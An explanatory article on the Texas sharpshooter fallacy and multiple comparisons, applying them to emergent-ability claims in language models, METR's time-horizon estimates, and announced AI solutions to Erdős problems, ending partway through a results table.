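# The Texas sharpshooter fallacy in AI capability claims and interpretability

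## The fallacy and the statistics behind it

The Texas sharpshooter fallacy is the error of finding a pattern in data, using that pattern to define success, and then presenting the match as a successful prediction. The name comes from a story about a Texan who fires at the side of a barn, paints a bull's-eye around the tightest cluster of holes, and claims to be a marksman. The story became popular in epidemiology, where investigators had to judge whether a handful of cancer cases on one street were more than a coincidence. In artificial intelligence, the same problem arises with capability curves whose shape depends on the scoring, announced AI solutions to open mathematical problems, and the meanings that researchers assign to parts of a neural network after seeing what activates them.

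### The story and its history

The story is older than its Texas setting. In *Origin of the Texas Sharpshooter*, on Bayesian Spectacles, the psychologist Eric-Jan Wagenmakers gives the earliest key reference as *The Logic of Chance* (1866) by John Venn, the English logician known for the Venn diagram. Venn describes a man who shows spectators a small chalk target on a door, with a bullet hole through its centre, and tells them truthfully that he fired the shot from an old fowling-piece at a hundred yards. But the man had aimed at the barn door in general and chalked the target around the hole afterwards. Venn thought that people often deceive themselves in the same way without noticing. They wait for an event, choose a description that makes it look rare, and then marvel as if they had faced those odds beforehand. Jewish storytelling has a version in which an archer paints circles around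 his arrows, and Wagenmakers returned to it in *Origin of the Texas Sharpshooter II*.

The epidemiologist Seymour Grufferman described the Texas sharpshooter in a 1977 article on Hodgkin's disease, in a passage reprinted in Decision Science News' *The Texas sharpshooter story*. He criticized reports of leukaemia clusters in which someone first noticed two or more cases in a locality and then chose the time period and area that made them stand out most. Grufferman wrote that such clusters show that cases can bunch together, but that they can't be used to tell whether the bunching is more than chance.

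The term was in use by June 1995, when a television review in The New York Times mentioned epidemiology's "Texas sharpshooter problem" (Popik, *Texas Sharpshooter Fallacy*). The best-known popular account is by the surgeon Atul Gawande. His New Yorker article *The Cancer-Cluster Myth* (1999) explains why neighbourhood cancer scares so rarely lead to a cause. In McFarland, a California farming town of 6,400 people, eleven children had cancer, four times the expected rate, and they had nine different kinds. Gawande explained that people notice the cases first and then define the population around them. Raymond Neutra, California's chief environmental health investigator, calculated how many apparent clusters chance alone should produce. With eighty kinds of cancer in a typical registry and 5,000 census tracts in the state, 2,750 tracts, more than half, should have a statistically significant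 excess of some cancer.

### The step that fails

The sharpshooter's argument has two premises: the shots lie inside this target, and someone firing at random would seldom put them there. The conclusion is that the shooter can aim.

This reasoning is decent if the target was painted before the first shot, because the small probability in the second premise applies only to a fixed target. If the shooter paints the target around the holes, the shots will lie inside it whether he is a good shot or a bad one, so their being there is no evidence of skill. Every statement about the wall may be true, as it was for Venn's man, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because it uses the probability for a target painted before the shots when the target was painted after them.

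Fallacy Files' *The Texas Sharpshooter Fallacy* also points out that even when chance did not produce a cluster, the suspected cause may be the wrong one. A contagious disease, for example, will cluster around a carrier whether or not there is a factory nearby.

### How often chance alone produces a hit

Statisticians can put a number on part of this. Suppose a researcher tests a null hypothesis, the supposition that nothing but chance is at work, and agrees to reject it when a result would turn up by chance with probability no greater than α. The usual choice is α = 0.05. One test of a true null hypothesis then gives a false hit at most 5 percent of the time. With m independent tests, the chance that all of them avoid a false hit is (1 − α) multiplied by itself m times, which leaves

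chance of at least one false hit = 1 − (1 − α)^m.

Testing many hypotheses at once makes it likely that some will pass by luck, which is known as the problem of multiple comparisons. With twenty independent tests at a threshold of 0.05, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 percent. The sociologist Hanan Selvin used this figure to warn colleagues in 1957, as the philosopher Deborah Mayo recalls in *Tour III Auditing* (2018). In Neutra's example, testing eighty cancers at a threshold of 1 percent gives each census tract a 1 − 0.99^80, or about 55 percent, chance of at least one false positive, so about 2,750 of the five thousand tracts would be expected to have one.

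A dispute over gravitational waves shows how this arithmetic applies to real data. The groups running two detectors, EXPLORER and NAUTILUS, examined ninety days of data from 2001 and found 31 events that both detectors had registered at the same time. They sorted the events by sidereal hour, the hour of the day measured by the stars, so that each hour corresponded to one orientation of the detectors towards the galaxy. Hour 3 contained four events, against a background estimate of 0.9. The groups reported a statistically significant excess and suggested that gravitational waves might have caused it, but they did not claim a detection.

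The physicist Lee Samuel Finn, in *No statistical excess in EXPLORER/NAUTILUS observations in the year 2001*, agreed that the probability of four or more events in an hour when 0.9 are expected is only 1.35 percent. But an excess in any of the 24 hours would have drawn attention. Substituting 0.0135 for α and 24 for m gives a 27.8 percent chance that pure noise would produce at least one hour this striking. Finn's calculation assumes 0.9 expected events in every hour. Using each hour's own background estimate, which ranged from 0.5 to 2.2, lowers the chance to about 15 percent, which is still unremarkable. Had the groups flagged any hour that passed the conventional 0.05 threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm would have been 1 − 0.95^24, or about 71 percent.

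The simplest repair is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold α by the number of tests, m. Each test then has at most an α/m chance of a false hit, so the chance of getting any false hits is at most α, even when the tests are not independent. For 24 hours, the threshold becomes 0.05/24, or about 0.0021. Hour 3's p-value of 0.0135 is more than six times too large. The drawback is that a real but modest effect will also miss the threshold.

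### When there was only one test

The correction handles the second part of Finn's rebuttal much less well. After noticing hour 3, the detector groups saw that hour 4 was also somewhat high, with three events against an expected 0.8, and noted that the detectors are especially sensitive to the plane of the galaxy at about that time. They had considered only this pair of hours, and they had a physical rationale for it. Finn replied that the detectors' field of view is so broad that the same rationale would have applied equally well to hour 1, 2, 5 or 6, and that noise would produce a companion like hour 4 somewhere among those five hours 21.6 percent of the time. Even this was a minimum allowance, because other results would have suggested other rationales, and nobody can list them all.

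The statistician Andrew Gelman and the psychologist Eric Loken made a general argument from this difficulty in *The garden of forking paths* (2013). They write T for a test statistic, y for the data and φ for all the analyst's choices, such as whom to exclude, how to code the answers and which subgroup to compare. A pre-specified test is T(y; φ), with φ fixed in advance. Fishing means computing the statistic for many values of φ and reporting the best result. The case between these is T(y; φ(y)), where the analyst runs a single test but the data influenced the choice of test. Gelman and Loken think most researchers do this, and that it invalidates the reported probability just as fishing does.

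"The Garden of Forking Paths" describes an imaginary study of whether Democrats and Republicans do better on a mathematics problem when it concerns health care or the military. An effect among men only would fit the theory, because men are supposedly more ideological. An effect among women only would also fit, because women are supposedly more sensitive to context, and so would a difference that appears only in the health-care version. An honest researcher who sees the pattern among men and tests only that pattern still has a problem, because nearly any other pattern in the data would also have led to a finding.

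Researchers facing this criticism tend to answer that they ran only one analysis. Gelman and Loken concede that it can seem unfair to fault people for what they would have done with other data, but they reply that a p-value already depends on data that did not occur, since it is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. Anyone who relies on a p-value has to accept questions about those other data sets. Gelman (2016), in *The problems with p-values are not just with p-values*, therefore concluded that it is not enough for a paper to disclose how many analyses the researchers conducted.

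*The Statistical Crisis in Science* (Gelman and Loken, American Scientist, 2014) compares two studies of women's behaviour across the menstrual cycle, both published in the same psychology journal in 2013. One examined voting and the other examined wearing red or pink. The teams used similar theories and methods, but they counted different days as fertile and excluded different women. They also chose different comparisons. One team reported a statistically significant overall effect, while the other reported a significant difference between single and married women.

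Forking paths differ from two practices that critics often mention alongside them. Data dredging is searching a data set for any striking pattern and reporting it as if it had been the question. Mayo's chapter gives the fictional example of Dr. Hack, a drug-company chief whose trial fails on all ten of its planned outcomes and who then orders the data cut into ever smaller subgroups until one shows a benefit. Hypothesizing after the results are known, or HARKing, is presenting a hypothesis drawn from the data as though the researchers had held it from the start. The two can occur separately, since Dr. Hack could dredge and admit it, and a researcher could HARK after a glance at a single table, without dredging.

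### Three remedies, and what a pattern is still good for

The most direct protection is to record the hypothesis, the data to be used and the planned analysis in advance, so that the target is painted before the shots are fired. Gelman and Loken support this where new data are easy to collect, as in much of psychology, but doubt that it can work in every field. Political scientists cannot create new wars or financial crises to study, and they already know the existing data too well to plan an analysis that isn't influenced by it.

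Another approach is to form a hypothesis from one data set and test it on new data. The psychologists Brian Nosek, Jeffrey Spies and Matt Motyl found a large and statistically significant link between political extremism and seeing shades of grey as closer to black or white. Before publishing, they repeated the study on a large new sample with a fixed protocol. If the effect was as large as first measured, the repeat had a 99 percent chance of reaching significance, but it gave p = 0.59. In an article for McGill University, a member of a cancer research team recalls a similar case, in which a set of molecules in the blood looked like a signature of one cancer but turned out to be spurious.

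When new data are unavailable, the analyst can correct for the number of hypotheses searched, m, using Bonferroni or a less strict method. This requires an accurate count. If the search covered the 24 hours of the day, m is 24. For Finn's hour 4, or for a path through the garden of forking paths, no one knows m, and an analyst can at best find a lower limit. Gelman and Loken suggest analysing all the relevant comparisons together instead of singling out the significant ones.

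A post hoc pattern, one that somebody picked out after seeing the results, can still be a reason to run a test. In the late 1960s the pathologist Arthur Herbst came across eight women aged fifteen to twenty-two with a cervical cancer that doctors had never seen in patients so young. He had no prior hypothesis, but the cases led to the hypothesis that a drug their mothers had taken in pregnancy was to blame, and later studies confirmed it. Sometimes the excess of cases is also so large that searching for patterns could not plausibly explain it. In Gawande's example, the Turkish village of Karain, a mineral in the soil caused mesothelioma in twenty-five people out of fewer than eight hundred, more than seven thousand times the expected rate.

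Most cases are less clear. In *The New Yorker ignores leukemia in Woburn*, the journalist Dan Kennedy (1999) objected that Gawande had left out Woburn, Massachusetts, where 21 children developed leukaemia between 1969 and 1986. That was about four times the expected number, the same excess as in McFarland. A fourfold excess is too small to rule out chance without further evidence, but too large to dismiss just by citing the sharpshooter fallacy.

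### Mayo, Rubin and the meaning of the reported probability

Mayo's *Severe Testing* (2025) gives the fullest explanation of why it matters to the evidence when somebody thought of a hypothesis. It holds that data support a claim only to the extent that the claim has passed a test that would probably have exposed it if it were false. The claim must agree with the data, and such good agreement must have been improbable if the claim were wrong. A dredged result meets only the first requirement. If a researcher tests 20 hypotheses and reports only hypothesis 13 because it came up significant, the procedure had up to a 64 percent chance of producing at least one such result from noise, so hypothesis 13 has barely been tested.

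Some statisticians deny that the search bears on the evidence. Mayo's chapter quotes the epidemiologist Steven Goodman, who objected in 1999 to adjusting a measure of evidence for "considerations that have nothing to do with the data". On this view, evidence is how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another, so it does not matter whether a hypothesis was chosen before or after seeing the data. Mayo answers that changing the method does not remove the error. If a dredged result lies 2.5 standard deviations from the null value, the data are about twenty times more probable under the best-fitting alternative than under the null. With even prior odds, the alternative's posterior probability is 0.95, and dredging produces a spurious 0.95 as readily as a spurious p-value.

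In February 2026, Mark Rubin of Durham University raised a different objection in *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach*. He keeps p-values but denies that searching inflates the error rate. Rubin argues that the 64 percent applies to the claim that at least one of the twenty null hypotheses is false. A researcher who reports only hypothesis 13 makes no such claim, and the error rate for that hypothesis is still 5 percent. He compares this to testing twenty athletes for drugs and publicising the one positive result, which does not make that athlete's test any less accurate.

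Rubin applies this to the barn. The sharpshooter tells a friend that the target was painted before the shots were fired. The sharpshooter can still validly calculate how often random shots would hit a target of that size if that reported procedure were repeated. The calculation is hypothetical, so the fraud does not alter it. But Rubin is explicit that the fraud invalidates the sharpshooter's claim to be an excellent shot.

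So Mayo and Rubin agree on the question a spectator would care about, but disagree over whether the reported number was wrong or merely irrelevant. The distinction matters in Rubin's example of athletes, because a positive test on one athlete is no evidence against another. Rubin's jelly bean example, borrowed from a well-known cartoon, is harder. A researcher tests twenty colours, finds that green jelly beans are associated with acne, and announces that jelly beans cause acne. A link with any colour would have supported that announcement, so the nineteen colours that showed no link matter to it. Rubin accepts that leaving them out can bias the broader conclusion, provided those results count as evidence of no effect and are relevant to the theory. Either side could therefore use the rule that readers need to know about negative results if a positive result in their place would have supported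 the same claim.

### Many targets, or one target drawn late

The economist Gary Smith, author of *The AI Delusion* (2018), uses the Texas sharpshooter fallacy to describe data mining, by which he means searching data until a correlation appears. In the Mind Matters interview *Can AI Combat Misleading Medical Research?*, he distinguishes two versions. In one, the shooter paints a thousand targets on the barn, fires, hits one, and erases the rest. In the other, the shooter fires at a blank wall and paints a target around the hole. His example of the first is a study that linked coffee to pancreatic cancer. As he remembers it, the researchers set out to study tobacco and kept testing other things until they found a link with coffee. The comparison patients, many of whom had ulcers, had given up coffee because of their stomachs, which made the cancer patients look like heavy coffee drinkers.

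Some sources distinguish the two versions by name. Fallacy Files' *The Multiple Comparisons Fallacy* reserves "Texas sharpshooter" for the target drawn afterwards. Wagenmakers makes a similar distinction when discussing Cicero, who asked in 44 BC who could shoot at a mark all day and never hit it. Cicero's archer needs many arrows to hit the mark, while the Texan needs only one. The remedies also differ, because a thousand erased targets can in principle be counted and corrected for, but a target drawn afterwards provides no count to use in a correction.

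Smith's remarks in the interview concern researchers who mine data. Mind Matters extended them to AI, arguing that more powerful systems will not fix medical research because analyzing larger data sets in more complex ways leaves the basic problem in place. This is right about a system that only searches faster, since it will find more chance patterns, but less convincing about one that logs every hypothesis it tries, because the log would provide the number of tests needed to correct for multiple comparisons.

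## Capability curves that depend on how results are scored

Language models usually improve predictably with more computing power and more parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, described abilities that seemed to break this pattern. They called an ability emergent if small models lack it and large models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the small models' results. On a graph, the score stays near random guessing until models reach a certain size, then climbs steeply. On one arithmetic test, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models until they reached 68 billion. The claim mattered for AI safety because a dangerous ability might also appear suddenly.

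Many of the examples came from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tests. Wei and colleagues wanted to know which kinds of task tend to be emergent, so two of them sorted 210 BIG-Bench tasks by the shape of their curves and listed 67 as emergent. They acknowledged that the sorting was potentially subjective, since someone has to decide what counts as near random. For example, BIG-Bench's creators had presented a periodic table task as a sudden breakthrough, but Wei and colleagues classified it as improving smoothly. Some curves were also noisy, and one of the emergent tasks, on logical arguments, had only 32 questions.

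### How exact scoring can produce a jump

A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the jumps came from the scoring. Their argument starts from the token, the word, piece of a word or digit that a model produces at each step. Suppose that the chance p of getting a token right rises smoothly as models grow. If an answer is L tokens long and earns credit only when every token is right, the chance of credit is about p^L. For an answer of ten tokens, this gives:

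| Chance that each token is right | Expected wrong tokens | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

A model whose per-token accuracy rises from 0.5 to 0.9 makes a fifth as many errors, but its exact-match score on a ten-token answer rises from about 0.001 to about a third. On a test of a few hundred questions, a true score of 0.001 will usually show up as zero, so the weaker model looks as if it can't do the task at all. This calculation treats tokens as independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues admit is false, but they only needed the general shape of the curve. Multiple-choice tests can also produce a jump, because the model gets credit only if it gives the right option the highest probability. The probability it gives that option can rise for a long time without improving its score.

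Schaeffer and colleagues tested the argument on four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, which multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers. When the whole answer had to be right, performance on the longer answers jumped as model size increased. When they rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens that must be changed, added or deleted to correct the answer, performance improved steadily instead. With more test questions, they also found that even the smallest models gave exact answers more often than chance, and that accuracy fell with answer length roughly as p^L, where p is the probability of getting each token right and L is the number of tokens.

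Schaeffer and colleagues also surveyed BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics and found that at most five showed an emergent ability. Two of them, exact match and multiple-choice grade, accounted for more than 92 percent of the emergent abilities that Wei had identified by hand. That percentage is weaker evidence that the metrics create the jumps than it looks, because these two would account for most jumps anyway if most tasks used them. In a more direct check, LaMDA's jumps under multiple-choice grade disappeared under the Brier score, which measures how far a model's probabilities are from the correct answer.

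Finally, Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately produced jumps in image models, where they knew of no earlier reports of them. In networks that compress and rebuild small pictures, the average error fell smoothly as the networks got larger. But when they counted only the pictures with an error below a cutoff, some cutoffs made the ability to rebuild pictures seem to appear suddenly. Requiring a network to classify several images correctly before it got any credit had the same effect.

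### What was chosen after the results

Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that a researcher can choose a metric that creates an emergent ability or one that removes it. Choosing a metric this way partly resembles the Texas sharpshooter fallacy, a name they don't use. The sharpshooter's cluster is an accident that probably wouldn't reappear if he fired at another barn, but an exact-match curve bends because of the arithmetic of p^L and would bend again with new questions.

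They did raise the possibility of chance jumps as well. With at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families, they noted, some combination might look emergent by luck. (They put the number of combinations at about a million, but their own figures multiply to 88,000.)

Exact match was an ordinary way to score such tests, and Wei and colleagues did not invent it to get a jump. But after seeing the results, they chose which tasks to call emergent. That choice is harmless in a description of 67 curves, though it makes them poor evidence that large models will keep surprising people. A fair test would fix the tasks and the metric, forecast the large model's score from the small models' scores, and only then run the large model.

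Any such test would still show an improvement, because the largest model could add and the smaller ones mostly couldn't. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) quotes figures from earlier work in which accuracy on three-digit addition was 1 percent for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8 percent at 13 billion and 80 percent at 175 billion.

Exact success may also matter most to users. Berti and colleagues give the example of a model that answers 2724 when the correct sum is 9724. Edit distance counts this as one wrong token, but the answer is off by 7,000. They also object that Schaeffer and colleagues drew one set of accuracy curves on a logarithmic scale, which makes a rise from under 10 percent to nearly 100 percent look gradual.

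A critic who looks for a smooth metric after seeing a jump can pick whichever metric gives the wanted result, just as a researcher looking for a sharp one can. Schaeffer and colleagues have a partial defence, because they derived predictions from their formula that could have failed, such as the decline with answer length. Another is that some smooth measures were in use before the dispute. Researchers already used cross-entropy loss, which falls as a model gives more probability to the correct text, to study how models improve with size. Wei and colleagues had plotted it for six emergent tasks, and in all six it improved among small models whose accuracy was flat. But they had also tried metrics that give partial credit on three tasks, and the jumps remained, so they thought exact match was an incomplete explanation.

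### Jumps that survive a smooth score

The models in that dispute are now several generations old, and later work fully supports neither side. Schaeffer and colleagues look right about much of the unpredictability. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes DataDecide, a large 2025 experiment in which continuous likelihood scores made five well-known benchmarks more than 80 percent predictable from runs that used 0.01 percent of the target computing power.

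But some jumps remain when the score is continuous. Berti and colleagues report that Du and colleagues (2024) still found them on two knowledge tests after switching to the Brier score and to the probability of the correct choice. Berti and colleagues also describe an experiment by Zhao and colleagues (2026), who trained 200 to 250 small models at each size, differing only in their random starting values. Near the size where a jump appears, the runs tended either to succeed or to fail, with little in between, but the share of successes rose smoothly with size. A graph with one model at each size can therefore show a sudden jump or a gradual rise, depending on which runs happened to succeed. Anyone who picks the steepest curves out of 210 will tend to pick some that are steep partly by luck.

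Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied models of 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs at each of five sizes. On a task that required continuing a repeated sequence, the probability of the correct token stayed very small for much of training, then jumped between two saved versions of the model. When they copied the later version's attention patterns, which determine which previous tokens the network draws on, into the earlier version, it gained most of the improvement. All ten runs succeeded at the two largest sizes, while some smaller models never learned the task. These results are strong evidence that something changed abruptly in the network. However, the jumps occurred during training, whereas Wei and colleagues had claimed jumps between models of different sizes.

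Sun and Wang (2025), also covered by Berti and colleagues, analysed thousands of models from a public leaderboard and found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks. This doesn't rule out sudden jumps in individual models, because an average over many models can rise gradually even if each one learned the skill suddenly.

In November 2026, the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* concluded that the choice of metric explains some reported cases of emergence but not all of them. It leaves open which jumps in behaviour reflect a real change in a model's internal mechanisms. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking whether a jump remains with a continuous score, with different prompts and after adjusting for task difficulty, and then looking for internal changes that come before it.

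### METR's time horizon

A better-known curve raises a similar question about analysis choices. METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, measures AI systems by their time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a system completes half the time. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, this is a measure of difficulty, and the AI itself usually works several times faster than a person. METR times skilled professionals on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and runs the AI systems on the same tasks. It then fits a curve to each system's results:

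chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon h is the value of t at which the chance of success is one half. METR's graph of these horizons against release dates, first published in March 2025, shows exponential growth.

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted its curves. A penalty on steep curves had made all of them slightly too shallow. Removing it lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent and affected earlier models less. In a research note for METR, Barry then examined how much other reasonable choices would change the estimates. The effects were largest for Claude Opus 4.6, the leading model at the time, with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours.

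| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50 percent horizon |
|---|---|
| A different curve shape | Up to 35 percent lower for recent models |
| Leaving out publicly available tasks | 40 percent lower for Opus 4.6, usually within 5 to 10 percent for others |
| Capping human task times at 8 hours | 10 to 15 percent lower for recent models |
| Allowing for errors in human task times | Perhaps 30 percent lower for leading models, but anywhere from 0 to 60 percent |

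In one check, Barry altered the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. This improved the model's results but lowered its estimated horizon from 12 hours to 9. The real failures on easy tasks had flattened the fitted curve and pushed its 50% success point towards longer tasks.

These changes mostly lower the estimates, but with reasonable choices they generally stay within METR's confidence intervals, partly because those intervals are very wide. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95 percent interval for Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours.

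The main reason is a shortage of long tasks. Critics of the original graph counted only 14 tasks that took people between one and four hours, the range in which the leading models of 2025 were advancing. One or two extra successes could therefore noticeably change a model's horizon. Kwa, who co-wrote the original paper, agreed in a note for METR that the lack of tasks longer than two hours was becoming a problem. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, but Kwa had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5. The larger task set that METR introduced in January 2026 still had no tasks longer than 30 hours. Barry considers the selection of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than any choice of curve.

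### Which conclusions hold up

The long-run growth rate is much more robust than any single estimate. When METR (2026) changed its task set, the doubling time stayed at 196 days, although the comparison reused the old estimates for the three earliest models. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, whereas counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28 to 47 percent. The horizons on the graph range from seconds to hours, so even a twofold error in one of them barely changes the slope of the trend line.

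An error that grows with task length is more serious. The doubling time could change if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger professionals, but ErnestScribbler could not test whether it had. Kwa notes that most of the longer tasks have only estimated human times, so a consistent error in those estimates could mislead people about how much progress sped up in 2025. The claim that growth has accelerated is therefore less secure than the claim that it is exponential.

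The significance of a doubling in time horizon also depends on the starting point. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. They found that difficulty hardly changed between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. They did not dispute the exponential growth, and the horizons are calculated without using release dates.

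This sensitivity is not by itself the Texas sharpshooter fallacy. METR would have committed the fallacy if it had tried the different curves, kept the one with the most impressive trend, and presented that trend as a prediction. Instead, it settled on its basic method in March 2025, before the later models existed, and published a correction that made recent models look worse. Task selection could still introduce bias, as Kwa acknowledges, because METR mostly builds tasks that current models fail but that future ones might manage within a year or two.

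The trend has also been used to make predictions before the results were known. On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted a leading horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, slightly above what the long-run trend implied. By early March, Opus 4.6 was at about 12 hours, up from 5, and Cotra already thought the forecast was much too low. However, the task set could not have shown whether the forecast was right, since METR warned in May that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

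METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities continued to grow exponentially. Models did worse where success depended on judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

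## AI solutions to open problems in mathematics

METR counts each model's failures along with its successes, but news that an AI has solved an open problem in mathematics usually leaves the failures out. Much of that news concerns the Erdős problems, the thousands of questions that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed in papers and letters before his death in 1996, often with a cash prize. The mathematician Thomas Bloom started a website in 2023 to collect them. It listed 565 solved problems and 652 open ones by the time Quanta Magazine published *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, after August 2026.

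The Erdős problems on Thomas Bloom's website gave AI companies a ready-made test, because they range from easy to famous and most belong to number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, where language models do comparatively well. Solving one is better evidence of ability if the model had no published answer to memorize. But "open" on Bloom's site means only that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a published solution and didn't find one, so one may still exist.

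In October 2025, Sebastien Bubeck of OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to Erdős problems listed as open. GPT-5 had searched the literature and found that mathematicians had already solved ten of them, but many people took the announcement to mean new proofs. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the claim "embarrassing", as the AI critic Gary Marcus recounts in *Erdosgate*. Bubeck deleted the post and later explained that the excitement was about GPT-5's help in searching the literature. AI tools did prove useful for this. According to Scientific American, they moved about 100 problems from open to solved over the following months, mostly by finding old solutions.

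Two hobbyists, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, made a similar mistake that Christmas. They posted an AI proof for problem 333, and within hours another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it in a 1977 paper. Their later proof for problem 728, in early January 2026, held up. These mistakes were about whether a proof was new, but even a list of new proofs gives little information about how often AI succeeds.

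### Successes without failures

Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, wrote in an early 2026 post that the bias against reporting negative results is one of the biggest obstacles to judging how often AI tools succeed. Someone who tries an AI on an open problem and gets nowhere has little reason to report it, and the report wouldn't spread far. Tao (2026) wrote in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, the essay based on his lecture to the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, that "successes are announced and failures are not." He added that announcements often omit how many attempts there were, how much computing and human help they used, and how far the solution overlapped with earlier work.

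The reported successes lack a denominator, the total number of attempts. Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven published a database of AI attempts at Erdős problems that includes failures. In early 2026 it showed success rates of 1 to 2 percent, mostly on easier problems, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*. Their site, *Problem Hunting with LLMs*, has separate labels for attempts that reproduce a known result and attempts that satisfy the wording of a problem but miss its point.

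Google DeepMind published an even fuller account. In one week of December 2025, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, ran an AI agent on all 700 problems then marked open. The agent's own checker kept 212 answers as possibly correct. Mathematicians could give a definite verdict on 200 of these:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
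| Answers with a definite human verdict | 200 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Correct and addressing the intended problem | 13 |
| Apparently new, in full or in part | 5 |

One could describe this outcome as 13 open problems addressed, or as a success rate of either 6.5 percent (13 of 200) or 0.7 percent (5 of 700). All three are accurate, but only the last compares new results with every problem the agent tried. Even that figure may slightly understate the agent's success, since people did not grade the answers its checker rejected.

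The drop from 63 to 13 is the most relevant to the Texas sharpshooter fallacy, because fifty answers were valid proofs of something Erdős hadn't meant to ask, often because the agent had picked the wrong meaning of a technical term. Counting them as solutions would mean redefining the problems to fit the agent's answers. The number of new results also fell from nine to five as the team searched the literature and consulted outside experts. Feng and colleagues judged that none of the five would make a research paper by itself. They followed Tao's advice to present the full figures prominently.

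These rates are for models from that winter. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, a famous claim Erdős made in 1946 about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. The mathematician Tim Gowers wrote that he would have recommended the paper to a leading journal without hesitation.

OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* on 1 August, with a token cost of roughly $2,000. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) immediately remarked that there was no news of how many problems OpenAI had spent that much on without a solution. A month later, theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the social network Mathstodon, passed on a rumour that OpenAI had tried about 500 problems. If so, the success rate was about 2 percent, but a rumour is a poor source for the number of problems tried.

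### FrontierMath Erdős

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave the clearest answer to Tao's complaint. Adamczewski and Bloom described the announced solutions as "a numerator without a denominator" in *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) and built a test specified in advance.

Bloom had criticized the use of his website as a benchmark because its problems vary so much in difficulty and many that AI solved were obscure and could be solved with standard techniques. For this test he picked 68 conjectures that looked especially hard and interesting. He included only conjectures whose solution by a human would merit a paper in a high-level journal. He acknowledges that the choice reflects his tastes. Seven of the problems concern Sidon sets, which are sets of numbers in which no two pairs have the same sum.

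Each model got one attempt per conjecture, with at most $300 of computing, 72 hours, and no internet access or human help. It had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The checking software also confirmed that the model had proved exactly the given statement, which rules out the misreadings that accounted for 50 of DeepMind's 63 correct answers. However, a model may find a correct argument and fail to write it in Lean, so the scores may understate mathematical ability.

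A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68, or 3 percent. The other four models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, resolved none.

GPT-6 Astra also resolved a third conjecture in the same run, disproving problem 1, which dates from 1931 and which Erdős called perhaps his first serious problem. OpenAI had not yet published the model's prices, so Epoch's software calculated its spending at GPT-5.6 Sol's prices, which turned out to be about half as high. Attempts that stopped at the $300 limit had actually cost $545 to $572. Adamczewski and Bloom recalculated every attempt at the true prices and found that the third solution had cost $405, so they left it out of the score. Including it would have meant raising the limit after seeing which solution exceeded it.

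The correction is imperfect because GPT-6 Astra paced its work by a display that showed about half of its actual spending, and it might have worked differently if the display had been accurate.

Adamczewski and Bloom then made many further attempts with the same model, some with larger budgets or a different set-up. Over all attempts, including the original run, it resolved five conjectures:

| Problem | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each success |
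|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

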